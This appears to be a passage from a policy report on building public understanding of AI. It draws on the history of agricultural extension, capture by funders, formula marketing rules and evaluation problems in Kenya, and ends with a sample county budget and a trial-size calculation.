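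The planning committees left people out because agents chose the members. Organisers of a citizens' assembly instead invite people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Members usually meet over several weekends, question experts and vote on recommendations. A deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is shorter and surveys people before and after they discuss a subject.

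What happens after a citizens' assembly depends on who asked for it and what they promised. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, parliament called a referendum, and voters backed the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on an assembly's climate proposals "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. The members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account.

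Most forums on AI have not led to a decision that anyone can trace to them. During Belgium's presidency of the EU Council in 2024, 60 randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and wrote messages on AI for European leaders. Ministers received the messages politely, but the EU had already negotiated its AI Act.

Taiwan offers the best counter-example. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random telephone numbers about fraudulent online adverts, many of which used faked videos of celebrities. About 450 people then discussed the problem online in small groups. Large majorities wanted platforms to verify who was paying for adverts and to share liability for victims' losses. By July parliament had passed a law imposing similar duties. The ministry probably wanted such a law already, so the forum may have added support for it more than it changed the ministry's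 view. Still, the question was narrow, and the ministry that asked it could draft a bill.

Participants' views tend to become more specific as they deliberate. In 2019 the British data protection regulator helped commission two juries of 18 people, who spent five days considering whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. They preferred accuracy in medicine and explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator then drew on their views in its guidance to organisations.

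Companies have begun to consult the public as well. In 2023 Meta funded a deliberative poll, run by Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford, of about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants were somewhat more positive about AI afterwards. Most would let chatbots behave like humans and use past conversations if users were told. In November 2025 the same laboratory ran a forum on AI agents for a group of companies, with participants in the United States and India. Also in 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed a few of its published rules as a result.

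These are real changes, but the company chooses the questions and decides which answers to act on, and it did not ask anyone whether it should build the next model.

### Consultations, incident reports and laws

Most people will never be invited to an assembly, but anyone can answer a public consultation. The results depend heavily on organisation. In early 2025 the US government invited comments on its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000, many from people who objected to companies training AI on their work without permission. The plan published in July included no copyright measures to help them.

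In Britain about 11,500 people and organisations answered a consultation on the same subject. Only 3% of those who used the online form supported the government's preferred option of letting companies train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. By early 2026 ministers had backed away from it. British artists and publishers had campaigned for months in newspapers and the House of Lords, so the government would have faced strong opposition whatever the consultation's results. A resident who only sends in one comment is unlikely to have much influence.

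People can also be heard by reporting things that have gone wrong. Patients in many countries can report a medicine's side effects to a regulator, but there is seldom an equivalent for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing news of near misses. Anyone can submit a case to the non-profit AI Incident Database. It is useful to researchers and journalists, but its editors cannot make a company reply.

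California has gone further with SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI, which requires the state's emergency services office to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. The law defines these incidents as events such as a loss of control over an AI model that causes death or injury, so a tenant wrongly rejected by software would have to report it elsewhere.

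Other laws deal with everyday decisions:

- Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell people when they use AI in hiring or promotion, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. People can complain to the state's human rights department.
- From January 2027, Californians will be able to ask many larger businesses how automated systems made important decisions about them, and in some cases to opt out.
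- In the EU, people can ask for a human to review many decisions that a computer made alone.
- Connecticut's state agencies must publish a list of the AI systems they use, which is close to the county list suggested earlier.

New York City's experience shows that such a right can do little if nobody knows about it. Since 2023, employers in the city who use automated hiring tools have had to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. When researchers checked 391 employers, only 18 had posted an audit. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received just two complaints in about two years, and that staff on the city's helpline had sent most test callers to the wrong place. The law also lets employers decide whether it applies to them, so informing applicants better would not have fixed everything. But an extension agent who taught jobseekers to recognize the notice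 and checked that the helpline worked would probably have found more people with complaints.

### Whether understanding is what's missing

Some campaigners and political scientists would say the public already understands enough. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. In a Pew Research Center survey, 58% of respondents worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

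On this view, the problem is that few people vote on the basis of AI policy. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone said AI. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually gets its way on issues voters don't follow, because politicians rely on industry for expertise and voters don't punish them for siding with it. If so, money would be better spent on making AI a bigger issue and on building institutions that respond to the public.

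Events in 2025 partly support this. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on states regulating AI, after governors, state attorneys general and parents' groups objected. They won by organising, without first having to teach the public how AI works. In August the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring a large data centre into the city, after crowded meetings about its water and electricity use. Residents had an issue they cared about, a date for the decision and seven council members who would vote on it. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, where the council had no say.

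People who think understanding still matters reply that these polls measure a general wish for rules. Someone who wants "rules" may have no opinion on whether a developer should have to pay for outside audits, and may change their answer when an opponent says rules will hand the lead to China. Legislators can also satisfy a vague demand with a vague law. If people worry about AI without understanding it, they could also end up with bad rules, such as a ban on a useful medical tool because of one alarming story.

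Both sides are probably right about different steps. General concern about AI is already common, so a programme that spends its time persuading people that AI needs rules is mostly wasting it. Far fewer people know which office decides, when it decides and what to ask for, and the New York complaints suggest that this is an obstacle. A programme for informed demand should concentrate on teaching this and leave making AI an election issue to campaigners, who don't have to be fair to both sides.

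None of this gives a county much influence over the companies that build advanced AI. Residents can affect what their council buys and answer state and national consultations as a group. The larger decisions will depend on national governments, and local meetings can at most help people learn how to put pressure on those governments.

### A checklist for each meeting

The example is a county about to renew its contract for software that picks out benefit claims for investigation. The organiser should work through the first six points before booking a room.

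1. Write down the decision and its date, such as "The county board votes on the contract on 14 May." If no decision is due within about six months, choose another subject, or run an ordinary lesson and don't promise influence.
2. Find out who can change the decision, and get that person to come. Invite their superior too. Someone from the press office is no substitute.
3. Get a promise, before the meeting, of a written reply by a fixed date. The reply can be no, as long as it gives reasons.
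4. Collect local figures on one page: how many claims the software flagged last year, how many of those people had done nothing wrong, how many appealed and how many won. Add the same figures for a similar county if they exist. If the county won't supply them, file a public records request and make the missing figures the first question.
5. Check what the law allows, such as a right to speak at the board meeting or to see the contract. Ring the office to make sure that the right works in practice.
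6. Invite the people whom the decision affects, and ask privately whether any of them would be at risk if they spoke. Let them send written questions without their names.
7. Ask someone who supports the software to explain why, and someone who doesn't. Residents then decide whether to accept it, refuse it or set conditions, such as having a person check every flagged claim. Record the minority's view as well.
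8. If other groups are discussing the same contract, tell everyone. People are more likely to act if they know that others will.
9. Choose two residents to deliver the request and attend the vote. They shouldn't be programme staff, who have to stay neutral about the result.
10. Meet again within a month of the reply and read it aloud. The group can then appeal, complain to the next office up, or accept the answer and stop. Publish the request and the reply together, including when the reply is no or never comes.

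## Keeping the programme independent of its funders

The peers, the county sheet and the meeting about the benefits contract all need funding, and most funders will have views on what residents should hear. Capture happens when a group with its own interest in what people are told steers a public programme. It seldom requires anyone to lie. An adviser can give sound advice on the subjects that suit the funder and leave out the others, and listeners can't easily notice what they haven't heard. In farming and infant feeding, the people who noticed were mostly outsiders, some of whom had interests of their own.

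### How county agents built a lobby

In 1911 merchants in Broome County, New York, were losing sales because farmers had no money, and the Lackawanna Railroad was carrying less freight. According to the New York Farm Bureau, the railroad and the chamber of commerce set up a bureau with the Department of Agriculture and the state college to raise farmers' incomes. Elsewhere "farm bureau" came to mean an association of farmers that helped pay for the county's extension agent and plan the work. Many states would not send an agent to a county until it had such an association, and by July 1918 all 99 counties in Iowa had one.

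Agents were therefore building up the associations that helped pay them. In 1919 the state associations formed the American Farm Bureau Federation, which lobbied Congress and had 967,279 members by late 1921, according to USDA's *A History of Agricultural Extension Work in the United States, 1785-1923*.

In a New Year message to all county agents in 1921, the Federation's president, James Howard, called the agent "the strong right arm of the American Farm Bureau Federation" and mocked agents who asked members what to do. Rival farm groups and businesses were already complaining to Congress that public employees were working for a private organisation. A House committee held hearings that year but never reported.

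In April 1921 the Department and the Federation signed an agreement that agents would serve all farmers, members or not, and would not recruit members, collect dues or run the bureaus' businesses. Alfred True, who signed for the Department, also sat on the Federation's executive committee without a vote. He later wrote the Department's history of these events, and his involvement may be why it treats them so mildly.

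The agreement still let bureaus pay part of an agent's salary and help decide what the agent did. From 1933 agents helped run the government's new payments to farmers, and by 1940 the Federation's membership had grown from 163,000 to more than 500,000. Parson, Walters and Gurr-Thompson, in *Seeds of Change*, a history of farm organisations in Utah, write that the Federation used the agents to gain members, though farmers could also afford the dues more easily as prices recovered.

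### Critics, defenders and the split

The best-known critic was the political scientist Grant McConnell. In *The Decline of Agrarian Democracy* (1953), he argued that the farmers' movement of the 1890s had spoken for common people in general, but that the Federation, the Department and the agricultural colleges had since formed a power structure that pushed aside everyone but the leading farmers. One of his main examples was the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor farmers and tenants. The Federation campaigned against it, and Congress abolished it in 1946. *Democratic Planning in Agricultural Policy* (Gilbert, 1996) also blames the Federation and other groups of wealthier farmers for the end of the county planning committees. The critics objected mainly to whom extension served, and checking the accuracy of its advice on maize would not have revealed that problem.

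The defenders had a reasonable case. Bureaus were open to any farmer, brought agents a much larger audience, and protected extension's budget. After Utah's governor cut the state's extension funds by a third, the Farm Bureau lobbied the legislature and won back some of the money, although it generally agreed with the governor about public spending.

In 1948 a Department investigation found improper ties between extension and the farm bureaus in several states. Two years later Walter Granger, a congressman from Utah, introduced a bill to separate the two. He was reportedly acting for the Farmers Union, which competed with the Farm Bureau for members and insurance customers, but that does not make his complaint wrong. The president of the Utah Farm Bureau testified that agents in his state already followed the 1921 rules, and that the bill might only stop agents having cake and lemonade with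 local people after a meeting. Opponents also warned that extension would come under complete federal control. The House agriculture committee shelved the bill by 17 votes to 8.

The separation came from within the government in November 1954, when Secretary of Agriculture Ezra Taft Benson barred the Department's employees, including county agents, from accepting free office space or pay from farm organisations. Iowa then replaced its bureaus' role with elected county councils that had their own tax. The councils may not engage in commerce, try to influence legislation, accept gifts or give any group preferred service, according to Iowa State University's *Background of Cooperative Extension Work in Iowa* (1981). Cornell Cooperative Extension's *CCE BC History* (2019) reports that in Broome County, extension continued teaching while the Farm Bureau kept the political work.

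Both organisations survived, so the separation was not fatal to either. Nobody seems to have measured whether agents then visited different farmers.

An AI programme could copy most of Iowa's rules, but not the one that forbade councils to organise any groups except 4-H youth clubs. That rule would prevent the tenants' meetings about software described earlier. A better rule would let staff bring residents together but not recruit them for an existing organisation.

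### When the adviser sells the pesticide

Farmers often get advice on pests from people who also sell pesticides. Identifying pests and estimating their numbers takes specialised skill, which is one reason farmers hire advisers (Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer, 2025). A farmer who lacks that skill will also struggle to judge the advice.

Wuepper, Roleff and Finger surveyed 733 Swiss fruit growers who were fighting an invasive fruit fly. Growers advised by public extension services were 9–10% more likely to use preventive measures such as nets. Those advised by private services linked to pesticide companies were 8–9% more likely to use synthetic insecticides. These differences remained after adjustment for other differences between the growers. But growers were not randomly assigned to advisers, and those who already preferred spraying may have chosen advisers linked to pesticide companies.

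Public advisers have aims too. The priorities of 942 farm advisers surveyed in Argentina, Australia, Brazil and New Zealand reflected the goals of the state or the industry, depending on the system they worked in. The Swiss growers who used nets were doing what public policy favoured, which may not have been what earned them most.

France tried to solve the problem by law. In 2018 parliament decided that a company could sell pesticides or advise on them, but not both. The Académie d'agriculture's *L'avenir du conseil agricole en France* (2024) lists the aims as independent advice and less use of pesticides. Farmers also had to get "strategic" advice from an independent adviser at least every three years.

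Most distributors chose to keep selling, and there were too few independent advisers to replace them. Agra's *Séparation vente-conseil* reported that by April 2024 the government had ordered an inspection in response to the policy's "failure". Patrice Martin, a deputy who wanted to end the separation, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that parliament had passed it without a proper assessment and had made technical advice harder to get.

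A law of August 2025 let distributors, such as farm cooperatives, advise again, but kept the ban for manufacturers and made the strategic advice optional. Advice must be in writing and billed separately. According to the ministère de l'Agriculture's *Synthèse des contributions*, seven contributors to a consultation on the detailed rules opposed or regretted the end of the separation, and two wanted the protections against conflicts of interest to cover all advice, not just strategic advice.

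The French law was too short-lived and worked too badly to show whether independent advice reduces pesticide use. It does show that banning advisers with a financial interest fails if nobody has hired enough independent ones to replace them. Similarly, a county that refused all help from AI companies and then ran no courses would leave its residents to learn about AI from the companies' advertisements.

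### Saleswomen dressed as nurses

Some formula companies seeking new markets in poorer countries sent saleswomen in nurses' uniforms to visit new mothers with advice and free samples. A family that used the samples could end up having to buy more, because a mother's milk dries up if her baby stops breastfeeding. Many families had no clean water and could not afford enough powder, so they fed their babies a weak or contaminated mixture. Jesse Anttila-Hughes and colleagues later compared births before and after Nestlé entered each market, and found that infant deaths rose among families without clean water.

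Living Goods promoters also visit new mothers and earn money from sales, but they sell products such as bed nets that most of those families could use. The "milk nurses" were a problem because their product was dangerous in many of the homes they visited and their uniform hid whom they worked for.

The paediatrician Cicely Williams attacked the promotion of unsuitable milk in a 1939 speech in Singapore called "Milk and Murder". In the 1970s activists published reports and organised a boycott of Nestlé. In May 1981 the World Health Assembly adopted an international marketing code by 118 votes to 1, with the United States voting against.

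The code allows companies to sell formula but restricts how they market it. *An International Code to Protect Breastfeeding* (2012) lists its main points, which include bans on advertising to the public, free samples, gifts to health workers and company nurses advising mothers. Companies may not count formula sales towards their marketing staff's bonuses. If the government approves, they may donate educational materials with their name on them, but the materials can't mention a brand of formula. The rule against mentioning brands suits AI courses well.

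Companies soon found ways round the code. World Breastfeeding Week (2006), a campaigners' publication, describes how they promoted "follow-on" milks for older babies, with brand names and tins that resembled those of infant formula. The code is also only a recommendation until a country passes it into law. By 2024 about three-quarters of countries had adopted some of it, but only 33 had laws close to the full text.

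### AI companies as teachers

AI companies already pay for a good deal of public teaching. In 2025 Google's charitable arm announced C$13 million for Canadian organisations to teach AI skills, aiming to reach two million people. OpenAI has run workshops with Older Adults Technology Services, an affiliate of AARP, the American organisation for older people. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for a training academy run by the American Federation of Teachers, a union.

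The best defence of these courses is that few counties could find the money to run them on that scale. AARP and the unions also reach people who would never enrol at a college, and company engineers know how their products fail. Learning to spot a cloned voice helps a pensioner almost regardless of who paid for the lesson.

The choice of lessons matters more. One OpenAI video for older people shows how to use ChatGPT to check whether a message is a scam. That may well help, but a teacher with nothing to sell would probably start by teaching people to hang up and ring back on a known number, which needs no product. A company also has little reason to teach people how to object to a hiring tool or ask for stricter rules on advanced AI.

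In the late 1990s Philip Morris ran advertisements telling teenagers "Think. Don't Smoke". At about the same time an independent foundation, funded by the tobacco companies' legal settlement with the states, ran a campaign called "truth" about how those companies behaved. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues surveyed teenagers in 1999 and 2000. Those who had seen "truth" had turned further against tobacco, while those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements were more open to smoking. Tobacco money paid for both campaigns, and the obvious difference between them was who controlled the content, though the survey can't prove that the advertisements caused the teenagers' attitudes.

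### Governments and campaigners as teachers

Governments that want faster adoption of AI can argue that voters elected them to raise living standards, and that their spending is open to audit in a way that a company's is not. They can also fund a programme for decades, as Congress has funded extension. Their bias towards adoption tends to come in through targets. The National Science Foundation's hubs, for example, must count the hours saved through adoption, and in 2025 the British government, together with companies including Google and Microsoft, set out to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030.

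A county has a more awkward conflict of interest, because it buys AI systems itself. The librarian works for the people who chose the benefits software she helps residents question. County money is still worth having, but a separate board should employ her, so that the official who signed the contract can't cut her hours.

Campaign groups want people to worry about AI, and some pay for material that explains why they should. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funds video makers and other creators who cover its risks. Campaigners can fairly reply that they have no product to sell and much less money than the companies. They also notice dangers early, and the formula code would probably not exist without them. A programme that shut them out would lose some of the people who know most about loss of control.

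But their sincerity doesn't remove the bias. Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone may think it irresponsible to give the other side equal time. An engineer who believes that AI will cure cancer may think it irresponsible to dwell on the risks. Both would be tempted to judge the programme by how many people it won over to their view.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard, but it protects people less than they might expect. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. On average, advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16, those paid for high guesses suggested about $20, and those paid for high guesses who had to disclose this suggested about $24. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not by enough.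 Admitting a conflict may make advisers feel freer to exaggerate. The programme should still name its funders on every sheet and at the start of every meeting, but it also needs other protections.

Mixed funding helps if no single funder can close the programme. A sensible limit is a quarter of the budget from each funder, with a year's notice before any of them withdraws. Mixed funding is not enough, because extension already had federal, state and county money when the Farm Bureau gained its influence. The programme must also keep funders away from hiring and lesson plans. Having several funders means writing several sets of reports, as extension still does. NCHEMS's *State Policy Analysis Brief* (2026) describes federal, state, university and county bodies that all oversee extension. A small county may not be able to find four funders.

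A levy would raise money from industry without letting companies choose the recipients. In April 2025 Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary donations for research, prevention and treatment with a compulsory charge, partly because people doubted that the donations were independent. A levy on AI companies would need a law, and ministers who controlled the money might steer it towards promoting AI adoption.

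The county sheet also needs approval from a voting panel made up of the two researchers with opposing views who test it, a librarian or extension agent, and two residents. Funders may comment on drafts only in writing, and the programme publishes their comments. If the panel can't agree on a sentence, the sheet gives both versions or leaves the point out. This process tends to produce dull prose. It also takes time, so the sheet's owner should be able to correct a dangerous mistake at once and ask the panel afterwards.

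A ban on promotion should apply to every funder. If a company funds the programme, classes should have no sign-ups, vouchers or branded accounts, and demonstrations should use tools from at least two companies. If a campaign group funds it, classes should have no petitions or membership forms, much as the 1921 agreement barred agents from recruiting. A government funder should not set a target for the number of people who start using AI. The ban would also disadvantage some residents, since a free subscription may be worth more to a poor household than the lesson.

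Finally, the programme needs someone outside it to handle complaints. The 1921 agreement had sensible rules, but the Department was still finding improper ties 27 years later. An ombudsman or the board of another county's library could hear complaints, publish them with the replies, and order corrections. Companies and campaign groups should be able to complain too, because rivals have a strong motive to look for bias. Some will complain to waste the programme's time, so the reviewer needs the power to dismiss repeated complaints.

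### What an outside judge should ask to see

A judge who sees only the published lessons will miss most capture, because it lies largely in what the lessons leave out. The judge should ask for:

- every funding agreement, including any clause that lets a funder approve content, use its logo or withdraw early
- income from each source over the past three years, with free software and staff time counted at their market price
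- drafts of the lessons with funders' comments, and a list of the topics that staff dropped, with reasons
- job advertisements, and the formula for any bonus
- recordings of ten meetings that the judge picks at random, made with residents' permission
- a record of whom the programme visited, compared with who lives in the county
- all complaints and replies
- an example of something the programme taught or published that a funder disliked, and what happened next

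The judge should also use the test with sound and unsound plans to check the course for bias, comparing the mistakes of residents who took it with those of residents who had no lessons. The course probably leans towards promoting AI if it made people more likely to accept unsound plans, and towards alarm if it made them more likely to reject sound ones.

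## Running the programme at scale and checking that it works

Training and Visit was the first extension system that many countries ran under the same rules, and it disappeared soon after the World Bank loans that paid for it ended. By then the Bank's staff had spent years disagreeing about whether it worked. A county that plans to teach thousands of people about AI could easily have both problems, since it will probably start with a grant and its results will be harder to see than a maize harvest.

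### A timetable for 38,000 staff

Daniel Benor, an Israeli extension specialist, designed the system to correct faults he saw in ordinary extension services. Agents advised farmers, but they also collected statistics, worked on family planning and answered to several departments. Some covered 2,000 families or more. They received little training after starting the job, and their supervisors often didn't know where they were.

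Benor gave each agent one job and one supervisor. *Sociological Dimensions of Extension Organization* (Cernea, 1981) describes how this worked in India. An agent served 600 to 1,000 farm families, divided into eight groups, and spent a day with each group once a fortnight, always on the same weekday so that farmers knew when to expect the visit. The agent concentrated on "contact farmers", about one in ten, who were supposed to pass the advice on. Fridays were for training, and Saturdays for missed visits and office work. Each supervisor oversaw six to eight agents, and a more senior officer oversaw six to eight supervisors.

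The system was first tested in Turkey, and India began trying it in 1974 in irrigated parts of two states. West Bengal introduced it in six districts in 1975 and decided that year to extend it statewide because early results looked so good. By the end of 1977, six states had projects that would employ about 38,000 people to serve 22 million farm families. Nearly a quarter of the staff would be supervisors, specialists and support workers.

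Cernea admired the system but noticed how much it changed as it grew. Each agent in the pilot areas served about 320 families, but statewide each would serve two or three times as many. Messages had to pass through more layers of management, and farming conditions varied more within a state than within one irrigated area. The statewide system was therefore rather different from the one the pilots had tested.

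### What happened when the loans ended

According to *Agricultural Extension* (Anderson and Feder 2004), the Bank promoted the system in more than 70 countries between 1975 and 1995, though a later paper they co-wrote gives the number as more than 50. The system cost 25% to 40% more than the services it replaced, mainly because it needed more staff.

The timetable was hard to maintain. Agents often had nothing new to tell farmers after a few rounds of visits, and farmers lost interest in seeing them every fortnight. Many contact farmers were better off than their neighbours, who were less inclined to copy them. Supervisors could easily check whether an agent had turned up but not whether the advice was good.

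Meanwhile the loans were paying for salaries, vehicles and travel. AESA, a network of extension specialists in South Asia, explains that when the projects ended, Indian states had to pay the salaries themselves and had less and less money for everything else. Agents without transport can't visit farmers, so a service can stop working even if it keeps its staff. Anderson, Feder and Ganguly (2006), in *The rise and fall of training and visit extension*, conclude that the system ended mainly because countries couldn't afford its running costs from their own budgets.

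Anderson and Feder have a good explanation of why lenders liked extension more than the borrowing governments did. Harvests depend on rain and prices as well as advice, so hardly anyone could prove what extension had achieved. Politicians in the borrowing countries preferred irrigation and roads, which voters can see. The uncertainty bothered lenders less, because it also made failure hard to prove. Extension projects were also easy to design and to make large. Development agencies put about $10 billion into public extension over five decades.

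AI programmes are likely to face the same split between funders. A national funder wants to support something large, while county commissioners see little that they can show to voters. The National Science Foundation funds its hubs for at most four years. The World Bank supported Kenya's extension service for 16 years, and the service was still unaffordable.

NSF also forbids applicants to offer matching funds in their proposals, whereas the Smith-Lever Act made states match federal funds. The ban presumably stops rich states from outbidding poor ones, but it also lets a state take the grant without committing any of its own money. Before hiring anyone, a county that works with a hub should ask its board to vote on how much the county will pay in the year after the grant ends.

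### Three answers from one country

Kenya tried Training and Visit in two districts in 1982 and extended it to roughly 90% of its arable land within about three years. Using a 1990 survey of farm households, Vishva Bindlish and Robert Evenson estimated for the World Bank's Africa Technical Department that the returns were very high. The Bank's evaluation department was sceptical because the benefits were hard to see in the country's harvests.

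Gautam and Anderson (1999) reanalysed the same data in *Reconsidering the Evidence on Returns to T&V Extension in Kenya*. Correcting several errors weakened the result, and when they also allowed for differences between regions, they could no longer establish any positive return.

Kenya had put more of its extension agents in the more productive areas. If a fertile district has twice as many agents as a dry one and grows twice as much maize, the agents will appear in a simple comparison to have caused a difference that is due to the land.

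A better method is to follow the same farms over time. *Agricultural Extension* (Gautam 2000) used a 1997 survey that re-interviewed as many as possible of the households surveyed in 1982 and 1990. This produced the opposite problem. Farms in the productive areas, which had the most agents, had barely improved since 1982, while farms elsewhere had been catching up, so a simple calculation suggested that extension reduced harvests. After adjusting for each area's initial productivity, Gautam found no clear effect in either direction. Different methods therefore made extension in Kenya look like an excellent investment, harmful or not measurably useful.

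The last answer is the most credible, but it doesn't prove that extension did nothing. Kenya had expanded the system so fast that almost no areas without it were left for comparison. Gautam thinks extension probably did some good in its early years. National figures are also inconclusive. Maize yields grew more slowly after 1982 than before, but the difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for rainfall.

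Simpler questions revealed more. The World Bank's *Agricultural Extension* (1999), a summary of the evaluation, reports that 7% of contact farmers, and 2% of all farmers, met an agent in the fields at least once a month. In 1996 the Bank suspended payments and fieldwork was badly disrupted for almost the whole year, but 60% of contact farmers and 88% of other farmers noticed no change in the service. Farmers wanted advice on complicated practices but mostly got simple messages about maize, which many of them already knew. They were willing to pay something for advice, though much less than the government was spending on them.

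Anyone could have asked these questions in 1985, but the full evaluation came out after the last loan had closed. By then the cost per household had more than tripled, from $3.92 to $13.29 in 1991 dollars. Anderson and colleagues argue for evaluations that are timely and independent as well as rigorous. In Kenya, a university institute did the interviews so that farmers would not associate them with the extension service or the Bank. The agriculture ministry agreed to run a separate study of farmers' opinions but then decided not to, for reasons Gautam could not discover. A county should put the evaluator's access to residents and records in writing before the programme starts.

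Randomised trials can measure whether extension works. *Can Smallholder Extension Transform African Agriculture?* (Deutschmann, Duru and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in western Kenya of a programme that combined training with loans for seed and fertiliser. Participants grew about a quarter more maize and made higher profits, but the trial can't separate the effect of the training from that of the loans.

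### Supervision and workload

Training and Visit was right to give agents only one job. Extension agents and health workers tend to collect extra duties, and Anderson and Feder point out that these usually take priority over teaching, because a supervisor can count loan forms more easily than what people have learned. The same thing happened to Ethiopia's health workers. An AI educator in a library will soon be given unrelated work, such as fixing printers, unless the job description rules it out.

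Supervisors in Kenya mostly checked that agents had followed their route, and more checking of that kind would not have helped much. A 2014 review by Zelee Hill and colleagues found that the quality of community health workers' supervision seemed to matter more than its frequency. In a later trial in Mali, about 150 health workers had regular supervision, and some of them also went through a summary of their own results with their supervisor. Those workers made about 40 more home visits a month, but the quality and speed of their care did not clearly change, so even good feedback may improve only what it measures.

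Large programmes also tend to drop the follow-up that makes training work. Popova (2021) compares teacher training in poorer countries with methods that have worked in studies, and finds that ordinary programmes give teachers fewer chances to practise and less support once they return to the classroom.

An AI programme could sensibly copy the ratio of one supervisor for every six to eight educators. The supervisor could sit in on one session a month with each educator and bring the test results from that educator's recent classes. If half of the residents have misunderstood the same point, the supervisor and educator can work out why. Educators should also use the monthly meeting to report what residents told them.

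### When the money stops suddenly

Governments knew years ahead when the Training and Visit loans would end, but health programmes had almost no warning of the aid cuts in 2025. In January the United States froze nearly all its foreign aid, and by March it had cancelled more than 80% of the programmes of USAID, its aid agency. Ethiopia's health ministry ended the contracts of about 5,000 workers whose pay came from American grants. The country's health extension workers are on the government payroll, so their salaries were safer, though donors had paid for many of the supplies they use.

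In March and April 2025 the World Health Organization surveyed 108 of its country offices, and 70% reported disruption to health services. Britain, France and Germany were cutting aid too. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that international aid for health fell by 21% that year. In December Kenya signed the first of a series of agreements with the United States under which governments keep some American funding but take over more of the cost over several years.

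A gradual handover is better than a sudden stop, but the history of Training and Visit suggests that notice alone isn't enough. The county asks every funder for a year's notice, and it needs to decide in advance how it will use that year. The usual response to a cut is to keep all the staff and stop paying for travel, rooms and printing, as happened in Kenya, where salaries took 80% of the operating budget. It would be better to close some sites and run the others properly. The programme should also store its lesson plans, test questions and results somewhere public, so that another county can use them if this one has to stop.

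### A budget for an invented county

The county in this example has 100,000 adults, and every input in the table is an assumption that a real planner should replace.

| Item | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost of one educator, including benefits | $80,000 | Assumption |
| Sessions each educator runs in a year | 200 | Assumption |
| People at each session | 12 | Assumption |
| Sessions each resident attends | 3 | Assumption |
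| Residents taught per educator | 800 | 200 × 12 ÷ 3 |
| Cost per resident | $100 | $80,000 ÷ 800 |
| Residents to reach, a tenth of adults | 10,000 | Assumption |
| Educators needed | 12.5 | 10,000 ÷ 800 |
| Total for a year | $1 million | 12.5 × $80,000 |

Two hundred sessions a year is between four and five per working week. That is close to the four group visits a week expected under Training and Visit, and it leaves time to prepare, travel and find the next group.

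A state hub's annual grant under AI-Ready America is also one million dollars. The hub has to serve the whole state, so no county should expect to get that much.

The table leaves out everything except educators. The following additions are assumptions too:

- two supervisors at $95,000 each, or $190,000
- rooms, travel and printing at $40 for each of 2,500 sessions, or $100,000
- sixty paid peers working 100 hours a year at $20 an hour, or $120,000
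- an outside evaluation, at $90,000

The total is now $1.5 million, or $150 a resident. Lower attendance would raise it further. If eight people came to each session instead of 12, the educator's pay alone would be $150 a resident.

These are annual costs, and some of what residents learn will go out of date. Giving 10,000 people one refresher session a year would take about four educators and cost $333,000 before the programme taught anyone new.

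Few counties could keep this up without a grant. Two permanent educators would cost $160,000 a year, or $1.60 for each adult in the county, and would teach 1,600 people a year. A county that can afford only two should hire them permanently and use any grant for temporary staff and one-time costs, such as writing and testing the lessons. Since it can't teach a tenth of the county every year, it should give priority to residents who are about to be affected by a local decision.

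### How large a trial has to be

Before hiring 12 educators, the county should find out whether the course works. Suppose 30% of residents can say which office reviews a decision made by the county's benefits software, and the course would be worth paying for if it raised this to 40%. The evaluator needs to know how many people to test.

If the trial is too small, luck can hide a real improvement or create a false one. Researchers usually set two limits on these errors. The *5% level* means that if the course does nothing, there is a 5% chance of luck producing a difference big enough to count as a result. *Power of 80%* means that if the course raises the share from 30% to 40%, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it.

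The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much answers vary from person to person. The last part is the square of the improvement the evaluator wants to detect, so detecting an improvement half as large requires a trial about four times as large.

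This formula assumes that a lottery assigns people one by one. A cluster-randomised trial, which would assign whole workplaces, congregations or clubs, needs more people. People in the same cluster tend to give similar answers because they share an employer or a noticeboard and talk to each other, so 20 people from one warehouse give the evaluator less information than 20 people from all over the county.

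The *within-cluster correlation* measures this similarity. It is zero if people in a cluster are no more alike than people from different clusters, and one if everyone in a cluster answers identically. The example uses 0.05. With 20 people tested in each cluster, the sample has to be 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large. Each group then needs about 690 people, which rounds up to 35 clusters, so the whole trial needs 70 clusters and 1,400 people.

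Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change | Clusters in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Test 40 people per cluster instead of 20 | 27 |
| Lose touch with a quarter of the people before the final test | 41 |
| Within-cluster correlation of 0.10 instead of 0.05 | 52 |
| Half the invited people never come, so the average gain is 5 points | 134 |

Doubling the number of people tested in each cluster saves only eight clusters, so it is usually better to recruit another workplace than to test more people in the same one. Poor attendance is far more damaging. The evaluator should list 20 people in each cluster before the lottery and test all of them, including those who never attend. People who attend are usually keener, so comparing only them with everyone in the other group would repeat the early Kenyan mistake of crediting the programme with a difference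 that was already there.

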